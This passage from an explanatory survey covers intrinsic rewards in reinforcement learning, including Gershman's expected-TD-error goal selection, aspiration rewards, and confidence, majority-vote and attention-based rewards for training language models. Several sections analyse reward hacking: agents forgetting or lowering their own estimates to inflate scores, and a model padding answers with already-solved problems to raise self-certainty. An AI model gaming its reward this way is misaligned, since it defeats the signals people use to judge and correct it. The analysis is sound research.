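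The agent has to compare errors within one activity. Otherwise it could move from the coin to the familiar door and count the drop in error from 0.25 to 0 as progress, though it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore divided the robot's experience into regions and tracked the error in each separately. The averages also need enough data to be reliable, so a skill that improves very slowly can look as unlearnable as the coin.

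Learning progress can't build up forever in the way that errors on the coin do. If an activity's average error goes from $e_0$ to $e_1$ and so on to $e_K$, the rewards add up to

$$(e_0 - e_1) + (e_1 - e_2) + \dots + (e_{K-1} - e_K) = e_0 - e_K$$

The agent's total reward is limited to its original prediction error only if the agent is also penalized when its error rises. If the designer rewards decreases in error but ignores increases, the agent can collect the same reward repeatedly by forgetting and relearning, much as Knox's agent stepped back from the goal to approach it again.

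There is some evidence that people explore in a similar way. Poli and colleagues reported in 2025 that learning progress and novelty both guide how four-year-old children explore.

### Curiosity in language models

For a language model, exploring means writing kinds of answers that it rarely writes. During training, however, the model often settles early on a few ways of answering. Dai, Song and colleagues addressed this in *CDE* (2025) by adding two curiosity bonuses to training with verifiable rewards. The first is higher when the model gave its own answer a low probability. The second is higher when several value estimates of the same partial answer differ more. They report a gain of about three points on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

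*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a curiosity reward to the scores of a reward model. The aim is more varied answers, since training on human preferences tends to make a model's answers more alike.

Random strings of words are also improbable, so a bonus for improbable text could reward nonsense, which would be another case of the noisy-television problem. Checking the final answer limits this if nonsense fails the check and the bonus is small compared with the reward for a correct answer.

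### Maximising the expected TD error

Gershman is concerned with a different question, how an agent could choose its own goals. He calls a measure that depends on the agent's own features, and that the agent can use to choose between goals, a subjective function. His main candidate is the expected discounted sum of the agent's TD errors:

$$U^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\delta_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

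The TD error contains a reward and two value estimates. Separating them gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\delta_t = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_{t+1} + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(\gamma^{t+1}\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\hat V(s_t)\right)$$

The first sum on the right is the return. The second has the same form as the shaping rewards of Ng and colleagues, with the agent's value estimate as the potential, so its terms cancel and leave $-\hat V(s_0)$. Averaging over many runs gives the formula from the first section, $U^\pi(s) = V^\pi(s) - \hat V(s)$. The estimates have to stay fixed, or nearly fixed, while the agent collects the errors, because otherwise the terms don't cancel.

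The corridor provides a check. Suppose the agent's estimate is 0.5 at A and 0 everywhere else:

| Step | TD error | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B to C | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C to the goal | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The total is 0.31, which is the true value of 0.81 minus the estimate of 0.5. If the estimate of 0.5 is at B instead, the first error is 0.45 and the second is −0.5. The second is weighted by 0.9, which makes it −0.45, so the two cancel and the total is 0.81. Only the estimate at the starting point affects the total.

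Because this is a case of potential-based shaping, the best policy stays the same as long as the estimates and the goal are fixed. Over a single run, the errors sum to the return minus a baseline of $\hat V(s_0)$, a quantity that policy gradient methods with a value estimate already compute. Gershman counts this as an advantage, because an agent could reuse mechanisms it already has.

### Choosing goals

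The new behaviour appears when the agent uses $U$ to compare goals. In Gershman's setup, each goal $g$ is a state, and its reward is 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise. An agent that picked the goal with the highest value would keep choosing the nearest one. If the episode didn't end, it would also stay there and collect the reward at each step.

Suppose the agent can choose between these goals:

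| Goal | True value | Estimate | Expected TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby and already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Further away and partly learned | 0.81 | 0.2 | 0.61 |
| Impossible to reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A value-maximising agent picks the first goal, whereas Gershman's agent picks the second and keeps picking it until its estimate is accurate. In the first section's example of a newcomer learning the corridor, the discounted errors sum to 0.81 on each of the first three runs and to 0 on the fourth. From then on, the agent gains nothing by choosing that goal again, which Gershman calls quenching.

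He argues that this leads the agent to goals that are neither too easy nor too hard. This is right for goals the agent has already tried, but an easy goal it has never tried, with a true value of 0.9 and an estimate of 0, would score higher than anything in the table. The agent would therefore probably work through easy goals before harder ones.

The noisy television is also less of a problem, because TD errors can be positive or negative. If a machine gives a reward of 1 or 0 at random, the agent's estimate settles at the average, and the positive and negative errors then cancel out. The agent would still get stuck at the machine if the designer rewarded the absolute value of the TD error, as some exploration methods do.

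Calculating $U$ requires the true value $V$, which the agent doesn't know. If it did, it would have no reason to keep a different estimate. In practice the agent would have to predict its future errors from past ones, perhaps by noticing that it has usually underestimated goals of a certain kind. Gershman says the choice of goals has to be predictive in this way, but he doesn't give an algorithm.

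The later version of Gershman's paper describes goal selection as a second decision problem, a meta-MDP, on top of the first. A state of the meta-MDP consists of the current goal and the agent's internal state $\omega$, and an action is the choice of a goal. The subjective function is the value function of the meta-MDP. Gershman acknowledges that any such arrangement could be rewritten as a single MDP with a larger state. He prefers two levels because the agent can search for a good policy in a much smaller space once it has fixed a goal. The agent may also persist with a bad goal, which he notes is common in people.

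When he applies this to TD errors, he sets $\omega$ equal to the agent's state in the world, but $U$ also depends on the estimate $\hat V$. For the upper level to be a true MDP while the agent learns, $\omega$ would have to include the estimates as well.

### When the estimate is too high

The expected error is negative when the agent's estimates are optimistic. For example, if a goal is worth 0.5 and the agent expects 0.8, then $U = 0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, stated that the error is positive in this case, which contradicts its own equation. The later version corrects the sign.

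The correction determines which mistakes the agent will fix. An ordinary agent that overestimates a goal chooses it, gets less reward than it predicted and lowers its estimate. Gershman's agent scores such a goal below zero and avoids it, so the estimate may stay too high indefinitely. It seeks out goals it has underestimated and corrects those estimates.

Gershman sees this as a strength of the theory when applied to people. People at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the genetic test. In other cases, animals seek information they can't use. Pigeons in a 1974 experiment could choose between a certain reward and a 50% chance of one. They preferred the gamble, but only if coloured lights showed in advance whether the reward was coming. Gershman explains this by supposing that the pigeons' estimates are too low, which makes the expected error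 positive. He supports this with a finding that pigeons choose the gamble mainly when the delay between light and reward is long, since a long delay should make their estimates noisier and more cautious.

The formula can thus account for both avoiding and seeking information, depending on the direction of the error. This is a testable prediction if someone measures the estimates separately. In the pigeons' case, the low estimates are an assumption of the explanation, so the experiment is weak evidence for the theory.

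Rutledge and colleagues (2014) found that recent prediction errors in a gambling task strongly predicted how happy people said they were at each moment. People also tend to prefer payments that rise over time, even if they earn less in total. These results fit the idea that people value positive surprises, but they don't show that people choose their goals by expected TD error.

### If the agent can lower its own estimates

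An agent that scores itself by $V - \hat V$ can raise its score by achieving more or by expecting less. Gershman wants a subjective function that is hard to game in this way, and he considers two forms of self-deception. If the agent made every state rewarding, its estimates would rise to match and the prediction errors would disappear. If it slowed its learning to stay surprised longer, it would obtain less value.

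The second answer relies on a version of the objective that mixes in ordinary value, with a weight $\kappa$ between 0 and 1:

$$\kappa V^\pi(s) + (1-\kappa)\,U^\pi(s) = V^\pi(s) - (1-\kappa)\hat V(s)$$

At $\kappa = 1$ the agent maximises value, and at $\kappa = 0$ it maximises expected error alone.

In the corridor, an agent could collect more surprise by learning slowly. With a learning rate of 1, the newcomer's discounted errors over all its runs add up to 3 × 0.81 = 2.43. With a learning rate $\alpha$, they add up to $2.43/\alpha$, so an agent that learns a tenth as fast collects ten times as much surprise. It loses no value, because its policy is to walk straight to the goal anyway. Slow learning reduces value only if the agent needs its estimates to choose its actions.

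Forgetting is a worse problem, because if an agent has learned that A is worth 0.81 and can reset that estimate to 0, then with $\kappa = 0.5$ its score rises from $0.81 - 0.405 = 0.405$ to 0.81. If forgetting also harms its behaviour, so that its true value falls from $V$ to $V'$, its score still rises whenever $V' > \kappa V$. At $\kappa = 0.5$, the agent could lose almost half of its performance and still score higher. If it could set the estimate below zero, its score would have no upper limit.

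Gershman suggests in a footnote that people may have different values of $\kappa$, which would make some more prone to self-deception than others. It would be safer for a designer to keep the estimates out of the agent's control. A planning agent could also score its plans with its current estimates, much as Everitt and colleagues proposed for reward functions. A plan to forget would then gain nothing, because the agent would subtract the same 0.81 from every plan's score.

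Gershman says the proposal is not fully worked out as a practical algorithm. He leaves its coverage of goals, its efficiency and its behaviour with very large sets of goals to future experiments. Gershman Lab's *Working papers* page lists the paper as submitted.

### Adding expectations and comparisons to the reward

Dubey and colleagues did run simulations of a related idea. They wanted to know why people get used to good fortune and keep comparing what they have with what they want, and whether these habits might help an agent learn. They used Singh and colleagues' method of searching for the reward that leads to the highest task score. Their agents were Q-learners with the reward

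$$f = w_1 r + w_2\left(r - Q(s,a)\right) + w_3\left(r - \rho\right)$$

Here $r$ is the task reward. The second term subtracts what the agent expected, according to its current estimate. The third compares the reward with an aspiration level $\rho$ set by the designer. Only the second term is an agent-internal signal.

The agents lived in grids with walls. They earned 1 at each step on the food square and −1 on poison, and a few squares were very hard to leave. The researchers tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with different aspiration levels and learning settings, and reported the best agent of each type. The average total task rewards were:

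| World | Task reward only | Expectations only | Comparison only | Expectations and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small grid, agent moved to a random square after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Small grid, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid, agent moved to a random square after eating | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

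The totals in different rows aren't comparable, because the agents' lifetimes differed.

Most of the benefit came from comparison. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 receives −0.95 on every empty square, which drives it towards squares it hasn't visited, just as the small penalty for hunger encouraged exploration in the Hungry-Thirsty domain.

A fixed aspiration $\rho$ doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends, because subtracting $\rho$ at every step lowers every policy's return by $\rho/(1-\gamma)$. The subtraction is equivalent to shaping with a potential of $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. By Wiewiora's result, a Q-learner with no aspiration would make the same choices if its estimates started at that value. Dubey and colleagues report that comparing rewards with an aspiration can't be reduced to starting with high estimates, but for a fixed aspiration the difference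 presumably comes from the starting values they tried.

The expectation term works differently. Gershman's TD error subtracts the present estimate but adds back the next one, so nearly everything cancels. Dubey's term subtracts an estimate at every step and adds nothing back. Putting $f$ into the Q-learning update and collecting the terms gives an error of

$$(w_1 + w_2 + w_3)\,r - w_3\rho + \gamma\max_b Q(s',b) - (1+w_2)\,Q(s,a)$$

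Dividing by $1 + w_2$ turns this into an ordinary Q-learning error with rescaled rewards and a discount factor of $\gamma/(1+w_2)$. The learning rate is $1 + w_2$ times as high. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w_2 = 1$, the effective discount factor is 0.495. Subtracting expectations therefore makes the agent more short-sighted and can change which behaviour is best. For example, a reward of 3 in two steps is worth more than a reward of 1 now at a discount factor of 0.99, but less at 0.495.

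This explains why expectations help when the food moves. An agent with only the task reward learns a value of 100 for staying at the food, which is the discounted sum of a reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99. When the food disappears, the agent takes a long time to unlearn this value, and meanwhile it stays where it is. In Dubey and colleagues' example, the corresponding value is 5 for an agent with comparison alone and 1.04 for an agent with both terms. The agent with both terms leaves for other squares much sooner.

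They kept the discount factor fixed in all their experiments and left its interaction with expectations to future work. An ordinary agent with a lower discount factor might have gained some of the same benefit.

### Aversion and dissatisfaction

In large grids where the agent returned to the start after every meal, the comparison term led it to avoid the food. The agent visited the starting squares so often that it came to rate them as very bad, and eating always sent it back to them. One agent learned to take three steps to reach food that was one step away.

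Since a fixed aspiration leaves the best policy unchanged, this must be a fault in the learning, and in a four-square example the agent did eventually recover. The expectation term prevented the problem by keeping the estimates of the starting squares from falling so far. Lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through the agent's life helped too. (The paper says that this did better than adding expectations, but it prints the same average for both, 145.15.)

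The best aspiration level also depended heavily on the environment. When the reward used only comparison, the best level was 0.9 if the agent could stay at the food, 0.05 if it had to keep finding its way back, and 0.001 in the large grid. The designer has to search for the best level, which requires a good simulation of the environment the agent will face.

Dubey and colleagues treat the reward $f$ that an agent receives as a rough measure of its happiness, though they warn that human happiness is much more complex. By this measure, the agents that performed best were usually somewhat unhappy. Agents with very high aspirations were even unhappier and performed worse.

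They also tested this with bandit tasks, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with random payoffs. When one option was clearly better than most of the others, comparison raised the total payoff over 5,000 choices from 4,384 to 4,649, and to 4,796 if the aspiration rose over time. A standard exploration method that favours uncertain options reached 4,876 without changing the reward function. When all ten options were nearly equally good, comparison left the agents dissatisfied, since they received lower rewards $f$ throughout, but the total payoff was almost the same with or without it, at about 4,790.

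In another task, the payoffs drifted continually. A fixed aspiration now did worse than none, with totals of 30,880 and 32,220 respectively. An aspiration that rose by 0.005 at every step did best, with 34,609, although the totals varied widely between simulations. The agent with the rising aspiration collected more and more task reward, but $f$ kept falling because the aspiration rose faster than the payoffs.

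None of these agents could change its own aspiration, which the researchers list as a limitation. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 receives 0.1 on every empty square, so it keeps returning to squares it already knows and will most likely never find the food. The results suggest that an agent that could choose its aspiration to maximise $f$ would lower it even further.

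## Confidence: language models rewarded for being sure

The curiosity bonus in *CDE* gave a language model extra reward for answers to which it had assigned a low probability. Several other methods from 2025 instead reward a model for being sure. They are attractive mainly because they need no answer key. For a verifiable reward, someone has to supply an answer or a set of tests for every problem. Measuring confidence takes almost no extra work, because a language model already computes a probability for every possible next token as it writes.

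*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement over rewarding models for confidence. Supporters argue that a trained model already has most of the knowledge it needs, and that its errors come mainly from uncertainty when it picks its words. Opponents reply that such a reward makes the model settle too early on a few ways of answering.

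### Self-certainty and the training loop

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, built a method called Intuitor, whose only reward is the model's confidence. They measure it by self-certainty, which compares each of the model's predictions with a uniform distribution $U$, where every token in the vocabulary $V$ is equally likely. For an answer $o$ to a question $q$,

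$$\text{self-certainty}(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\mathrm{KL}\left(U \,\|\, p_i\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\left(U \,\|\, p_i\right) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j \in V}\log\frac{1/|V|}{p_i(j)}$$

Here $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_i(j)$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$ at position $i$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same.

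Suppose the vocabulary contains only "yes" and "no". A 50/50 prediction is uniform, so it scores 0. A prediction of 90% "yes" and 10% "no" scores

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + \tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

(A nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms.) A prediction of 10% "yes" and 90% "no" also scores 0.51. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the score is the same whichever word is right.

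The training loop is GRPO with self-certainty in place of the grader's score, so training raises the probability of the answers with higher self-certainty in each group. The loop keeps the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model.

Unlike a verifiable reward, self-certainty changes the model even when every answer in the group is wrong. If four wrong answers have self-certainties of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so training most strongly reinforces the wrong answer the model is surest of.

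### What Intuitor achieved

Zhao and colleagues mainly trained two small models from Qwen2.5, a family of open models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The training set was MATH, with 7,500 competition problems. Each update used 128 problems and seven answers per problem, and a run lasted 58 updates, or about one pass through the data. They compared Intuitor with GRPO using the correct answers, and with GRPO using the model's own most common answer as if it were correct. They also trained a version of Intuitor on programming problems, without giving it any tests. The results for the model with three billion parameters were:

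| Training | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 (competition maths) | LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| GRPO, correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| GRPO, most common answers | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Intuitor, maths problems | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |
| Intuitor, programming problems | 74.3% | 57.2% | 15.3% | 41.1% |

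Intuitor came within a few points of GRPO on maths without using correct answers. More surprisingly, training on maths also improved the model's programming. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty rewards the whole answer instead of only the result, which encourages the model to explain its reasoning before writing code.

However, the programming result is sensitive to the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With weights of 0, 0.0001, 0.005 and 0.01, the LiveCodeBench scores were 8.1%, 9.0%, 15.3% and 13.0%, so two of the four settings gave no improvement over the untrained model. Some of the gain may come from following instructions better. In one published example, the model returned the placeholder "YOUR CODE HERE" until at least the 20th update, and only later attempted the problem. For Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Intuitor and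 GRPO scored within about a point of each other on LiveCodeBench.

Nearly all of Intuitor's improvement on competition maths came in the first sixth of training. After ten updates, it had reached 61.8%, compared with 59.6% for GRPO, but by the end of the run it had slipped to 61.2% while GRPO had risen to 63.6%. Intuitor may be more useful as a preliminary stage, since one pass of Intuitor followed by one of GRPO reached 67.2%, against 64.4% for two passes of GRPO.

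### Raising the score without better answers

Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so a model can raise it by adding text that is easy to predict. If an answer of 100 tokens averages 10 nats and the model appends 100 tokens that average 20, the score rises to 15 although the answer is no better.

Zhao and colleagues saw this happen when a frozen copy of the original model computed the scores. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to append to its answers a second problem that it had already solved. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the model in training computed its own scores, and they conclude that a reward that changes along with the model prevents such exploitation.

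Their results with larger models make that conclusion doubtful. The 7-billion-parameter model tended to solve the given problem and then start an unrelated one, and ordinary Intuitor training made this worse. They stabilised training by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more answers per problem. Using self-certainty directly as a training loss, instead of as a score for comparing answers, also led to collapse.

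### Entropy and majority votes

A related reward is low entropy, which Prabhudesai and colleagues used in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) and Agarwal and colleagues tested in the same year. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, and the reward is its negative, averaged over the answer:

$$r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H(p_t), \qquad H(p_t) = -\sum_{j \in V}p_t(j)\log p_t(j)$$

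In the two-word example, a 50/50 prediction has a reward of −0.69, a 90/10 prediction −0.33 and a 99/1 prediction −0.06. This reward cannot exceed zero. Self-certainty is 1.61 for the 99/1 prediction and has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the model's probabilities for unlikely words approach zero.

Prabhudesai and colleagues report improvements with Qwen, Mistral and Llama models on several maths and science benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues found the entropy reward less stable than self-certainty. Their smallest Qwen model, which already tended to repeat itself, ended up printing the same character whatever the prompt. The 3-billion-parameter model peaked at about the same level as with Intuitor but then declined.

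In Zuo and colleagues' method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model answers each question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. If five of eight answers are 12, two are 15 and one is 7, the five get 1 and the others get 0, even if the right answer is 15. The reward is an agent-internal signal, even though an outside observer could count the votes, because the same answer could get 1 when one model gives it and 0 when another does. TTRL works only for questions whose answers a program can easily compare.

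### Why this can work

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains these methods as sharpening, meaning that they make the model's most likely answers even more likely.

Suppose a model's most common answer is right on seven out of ten math problems, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other three, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one 20% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70% because it gets the first seven right every time. But it has learned no new mathematics, and it no longer gets the other three right even occasionally.

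For majority voting, He and colleagues work out how fast this happens. Let $p$ be the probability of the favourite answer and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. If an update went all the way to the best policy for the present reward, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a favourite answer that starts at 60% would rise to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real updates move only part of the way to these values, but the researchers prove that the probability still approaches 100% if each update raises it and the favourite answer stays the same.

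They then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model only became surer of its initial answer. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

The theorem alone predicts that accuracy in the ten-problem example levels off at 70%. It doesn't explain why accuracy would later fall below where it started. For that to happen, training on some problems must change the model's favourite answers to others.

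### When gains turned into losses

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested self-certainty and two entropy-type rewards in a setup close to Intuitor's, with the same training problems, the same batch size and one of the same models. Performance generally improved for about 20 updates, enough to cover only about a third of the training problems, and then declined, eventually to below its starting level.

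Most of the early gain came from the format of the answers. The graders expected the final answer in a box, and a correct answer outside the box didn't count. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, the numbers of correct answers were:

| Update | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, apparently because it swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.) A benchmark that counts only boxed answers would show a gain of 28 at update 20, even though the model was solving two fewer problems than before.

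Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait", which a model uses to question its own reasoning, tend to occur where its predictions are uncertain. As training reduced the uncertainty, these words became rarer, and the model settled on its first idea more often. Instruction-tuned models, which had already learned to follow formats and were more confident from the start, gained little. Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, improved throughout.

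He et al. ran longer tests with five confidence rewards. Training on majority votes at first matched training on correct answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty weight and the number of answers per problem, and nearly every setting eventually failed. With the most stable combination they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through some 17,000 problems.

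The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities and falls as the answer gets longer. If each token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer less than 0.0001. Rewards averaged over tokens avoid this, but the two entropy-type rewards led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly.

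The starting model also mattered a great deal. In the following table, "reward accuracy" is the share of cases in which the majority-vote reward matched a reward based on the correct answer.

| Starting model | Reward | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty or entropy | Gains until about update 20, then decline |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Majority vote | Reward accuracy near zero by update 200 |
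| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Majority vote | Reward accuracy above 80% throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Majority vote | Failed by update 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Majority vote | Improved at first, collapsed later |

The first row comes from Zhang and colleagues and the rest from He and colleagues. The two papers used different data and settings, so the update numbers are only roughly comparable. In both pairs that He and colleagues tested, the model with further training on worked examples lasted longer than the base model. Zhang and colleagues use a model's initial uncertainty to predict success. He and colleagues take their result as evidence against this, because the base models were more uncertain and failed sooner. However, the two papers measure different things, since a model can remain stable without improving.

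Over 600 updates, Qwen3-1.7B-Base did not collapse when it trained on 32 or 128 problems, but it did when it trained on 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing much else. They therefore recommend confidence rewards for adapting a model to a small set of problems it has to solve. Training on the 40 problems of one mathematics competition improved results on those problems and on a different competition.

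The strangest of these experiments used 32 problems chosen because the model's most common answer to them was nearly always wrong. Training reinforced the wrong answers, yet scores on two other sets of problems went up.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by GRPO with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* lists these gains on MATH500:

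| An answer earns 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It has the right format | 13.8 |

If rewards assigned by coin toss raise a model's score by 21 points, a 27-point gain from majority voting is weak evidence that the votes contain useful information. But the meaningless rewards often failed to help models from other families.

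A random reward should push each answer up as often as down, so it's not obvious how it could teach a model anything. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping doesn't restrict its increases. Random pushes therefore don't cancel out exactly, and habits that are already strong can grow stronger.

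One such habit in Qwen's maths models is reasoning by writing code. Training with spurious rewards increased the share of answers that did this from about 65% to over 90%, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary by one of the paper's co-authors. Answers that used code were also more often correct. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, and warns against treating entropy as a replacement for real reward signals.

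Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to contaminated data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training on spurious rewards activates shortcuts to memorised answers, and looks for those shortcuts inside the network. It counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That criterion alone would also include problems the model had really learned to solve.

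These explanations are compatible with sharpening, because each describes training that brings out something the model could already do. They differ on whether that something is a useful way of reasoning or a remembered answer.

### What a fair comparison requires

A test of a confidence reward should include a random reward and a format reward on the same starting model for comparison. Zhao and colleagues tried random rewards, which badly damaged their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the effect of random rewards can't explain Intuitor's gains there. They left formatting rewards for future work, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that format could account for much of the early improvement. Counting correct answers separately from correctly formatted ones would settle this.

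The test also needs models from several families, preferably including one whose training data is public, such as OLMo-2. When Zhao and colleagues trained OLMo-2 with Intuitor, its maths score rose from 30.2% to 37.2%, compared with 37.4% for GRPO with correct answers. This is better evidence than the Qwen results, because anyone can check OLMo-2's training data for leaked problems. Intuitor raised Llama-3.2-3B's score less, from 43.6% to 47.6%, compared with 49.4% for GRPO. That model was already instruction-tuned, and training the base version did not raise its near-zero accuracy.

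Researchers should tune each method separately. Zhao and colleagues used identical settings for Intuitor and GRPO, which may favour one of them, given how much the penalty weight affected the programming scores. Runs should also be long enough to show a decline, since a run that stops after 58 updates can't rule out a collapse after 1,000.

A developer still needs correct answers to know when to stop training, because the confidence reward keeps rising after accuracy has started to fall. He et al. propose measuring how long a model trains on this reward before its reward accuracy drops below 1%, as a quick test of whether it would benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach that point also gained more from training on correct answers. The researchers say the test requires no correct answers, but they define reward accuracy by comparing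 each reward with the one the correct answer would have earned.

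## Attention: training on a model's attention weights

Confidence rewards measure how sure a language model is of its next token, based on the network's final output. Researchers have also begun to train models on attention weights, which the network computes earlier and which control how information moves between tokens.

Language models are transformers, networks with many layers that each contain several attention heads. At position $t$ in a text, a head gives every position $s$ up to and including $t$ a weight $A_{t,s}$. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Each position also has a value vector $v_s$, a list of numbers that the head can pass on, and the head's output is the weighted average

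$$c_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\,v_s$$

If a text contains "x = 4" followed by "What is 3x?", a head might give the "4" a weight of 0.7 just before the model writes the answer. The head's output would then consist mostly of information from that token. A head's weights for all pairs of positions form its attention map. Even a small model such as Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so it produces 672 maps for every answer. Training on attention requires selecting some of these maps or averaging them.

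### Giving some tokens more credit

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, use attention to find tokens that should get a larger one. Their main measure is how much attention a token receives from the tokens 10 to 100 positions after it, averaged over the heads that attend furthest back. High-scoring tokens, which they call anchors, tend to be definitions, intermediate results or decisions. A second measure finds tokens that open a new phrase, where heads that normally attend to nearby tokens attend further back.

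The training procedure multiplies the advantage of the top 40% of tokens by 1.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. In the earlier example of four answers with one correct, the correct answer's anchors get an advantage of 2.60 instead of 1.73, and the anchors in a wrong answer get −0.87 instead of −0.58. The multiplier is the weight $w_t$ on credit from the first section, and the reward still depends only on the final answer. The best version combines both measures and, when an anchor follows almost automatically from the words just before it, moves part of the anchor's bonus back to the token that opened the phrase.

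For a model with eight billion parameters, the average scores on five maths benchmarks were:

| Tokens that get extra credit | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 39.4 |
| Random tokens | 39.6 |
| Tokens the model was least sure of | 40.1 |
| Top 40% by the combined attention measure | 43.2 |
| Bottom 40% by the same measure | 32.5 |
| All tokens | 39.8 |

The random and bottom-40% comparisons are good evidence that the choice of tokens matters. The size of the gain is less certain, because most of it appears only with the top 40% of tokens, and the researchers compared different percentages on the same benchmarks they used to report results. With the top 20%, 60% or 80%, the average was between 40.2 and 40.7. The method also raised a Llama-based reasoning model's score from 47.3 to 49.3, so the benefit isn't confined to Qwen models.

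Li, Dong and colleagues also tested whether anchors influence what follows. On 70 maths problems, they forced the model to write a different token at one position and then let it continue. In 87% of trials, changing an anchor altered the rest of the answer more than changing a low-scoring token did. Attention can therefore help locate influential tokens. But the experiment changed the tokens themselves, so it doesn't show that the attention weights give them their influence. The researchers describe their measures as a way to locate such positions, not as a complete account of how the model reasons.

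Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, apply the same idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They ask the model which answer in a pair is better, then weight each token by the attention it receives from the one-word verdict. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 49.0% under ordinary DPO to 60.8% on one benchmark, but lowered it from 54.0% to 52.1% on another. They also had the model write down how important each part of an answer was, and training on those stated weights gave win rates of 58.0% and 61.4%, with about a sixth as many examples but up to five passes through them. Attention weights took less compute to obtain, but they weren't clearly a better guide to importance than the stated weights.

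### Optimising the attention distribution

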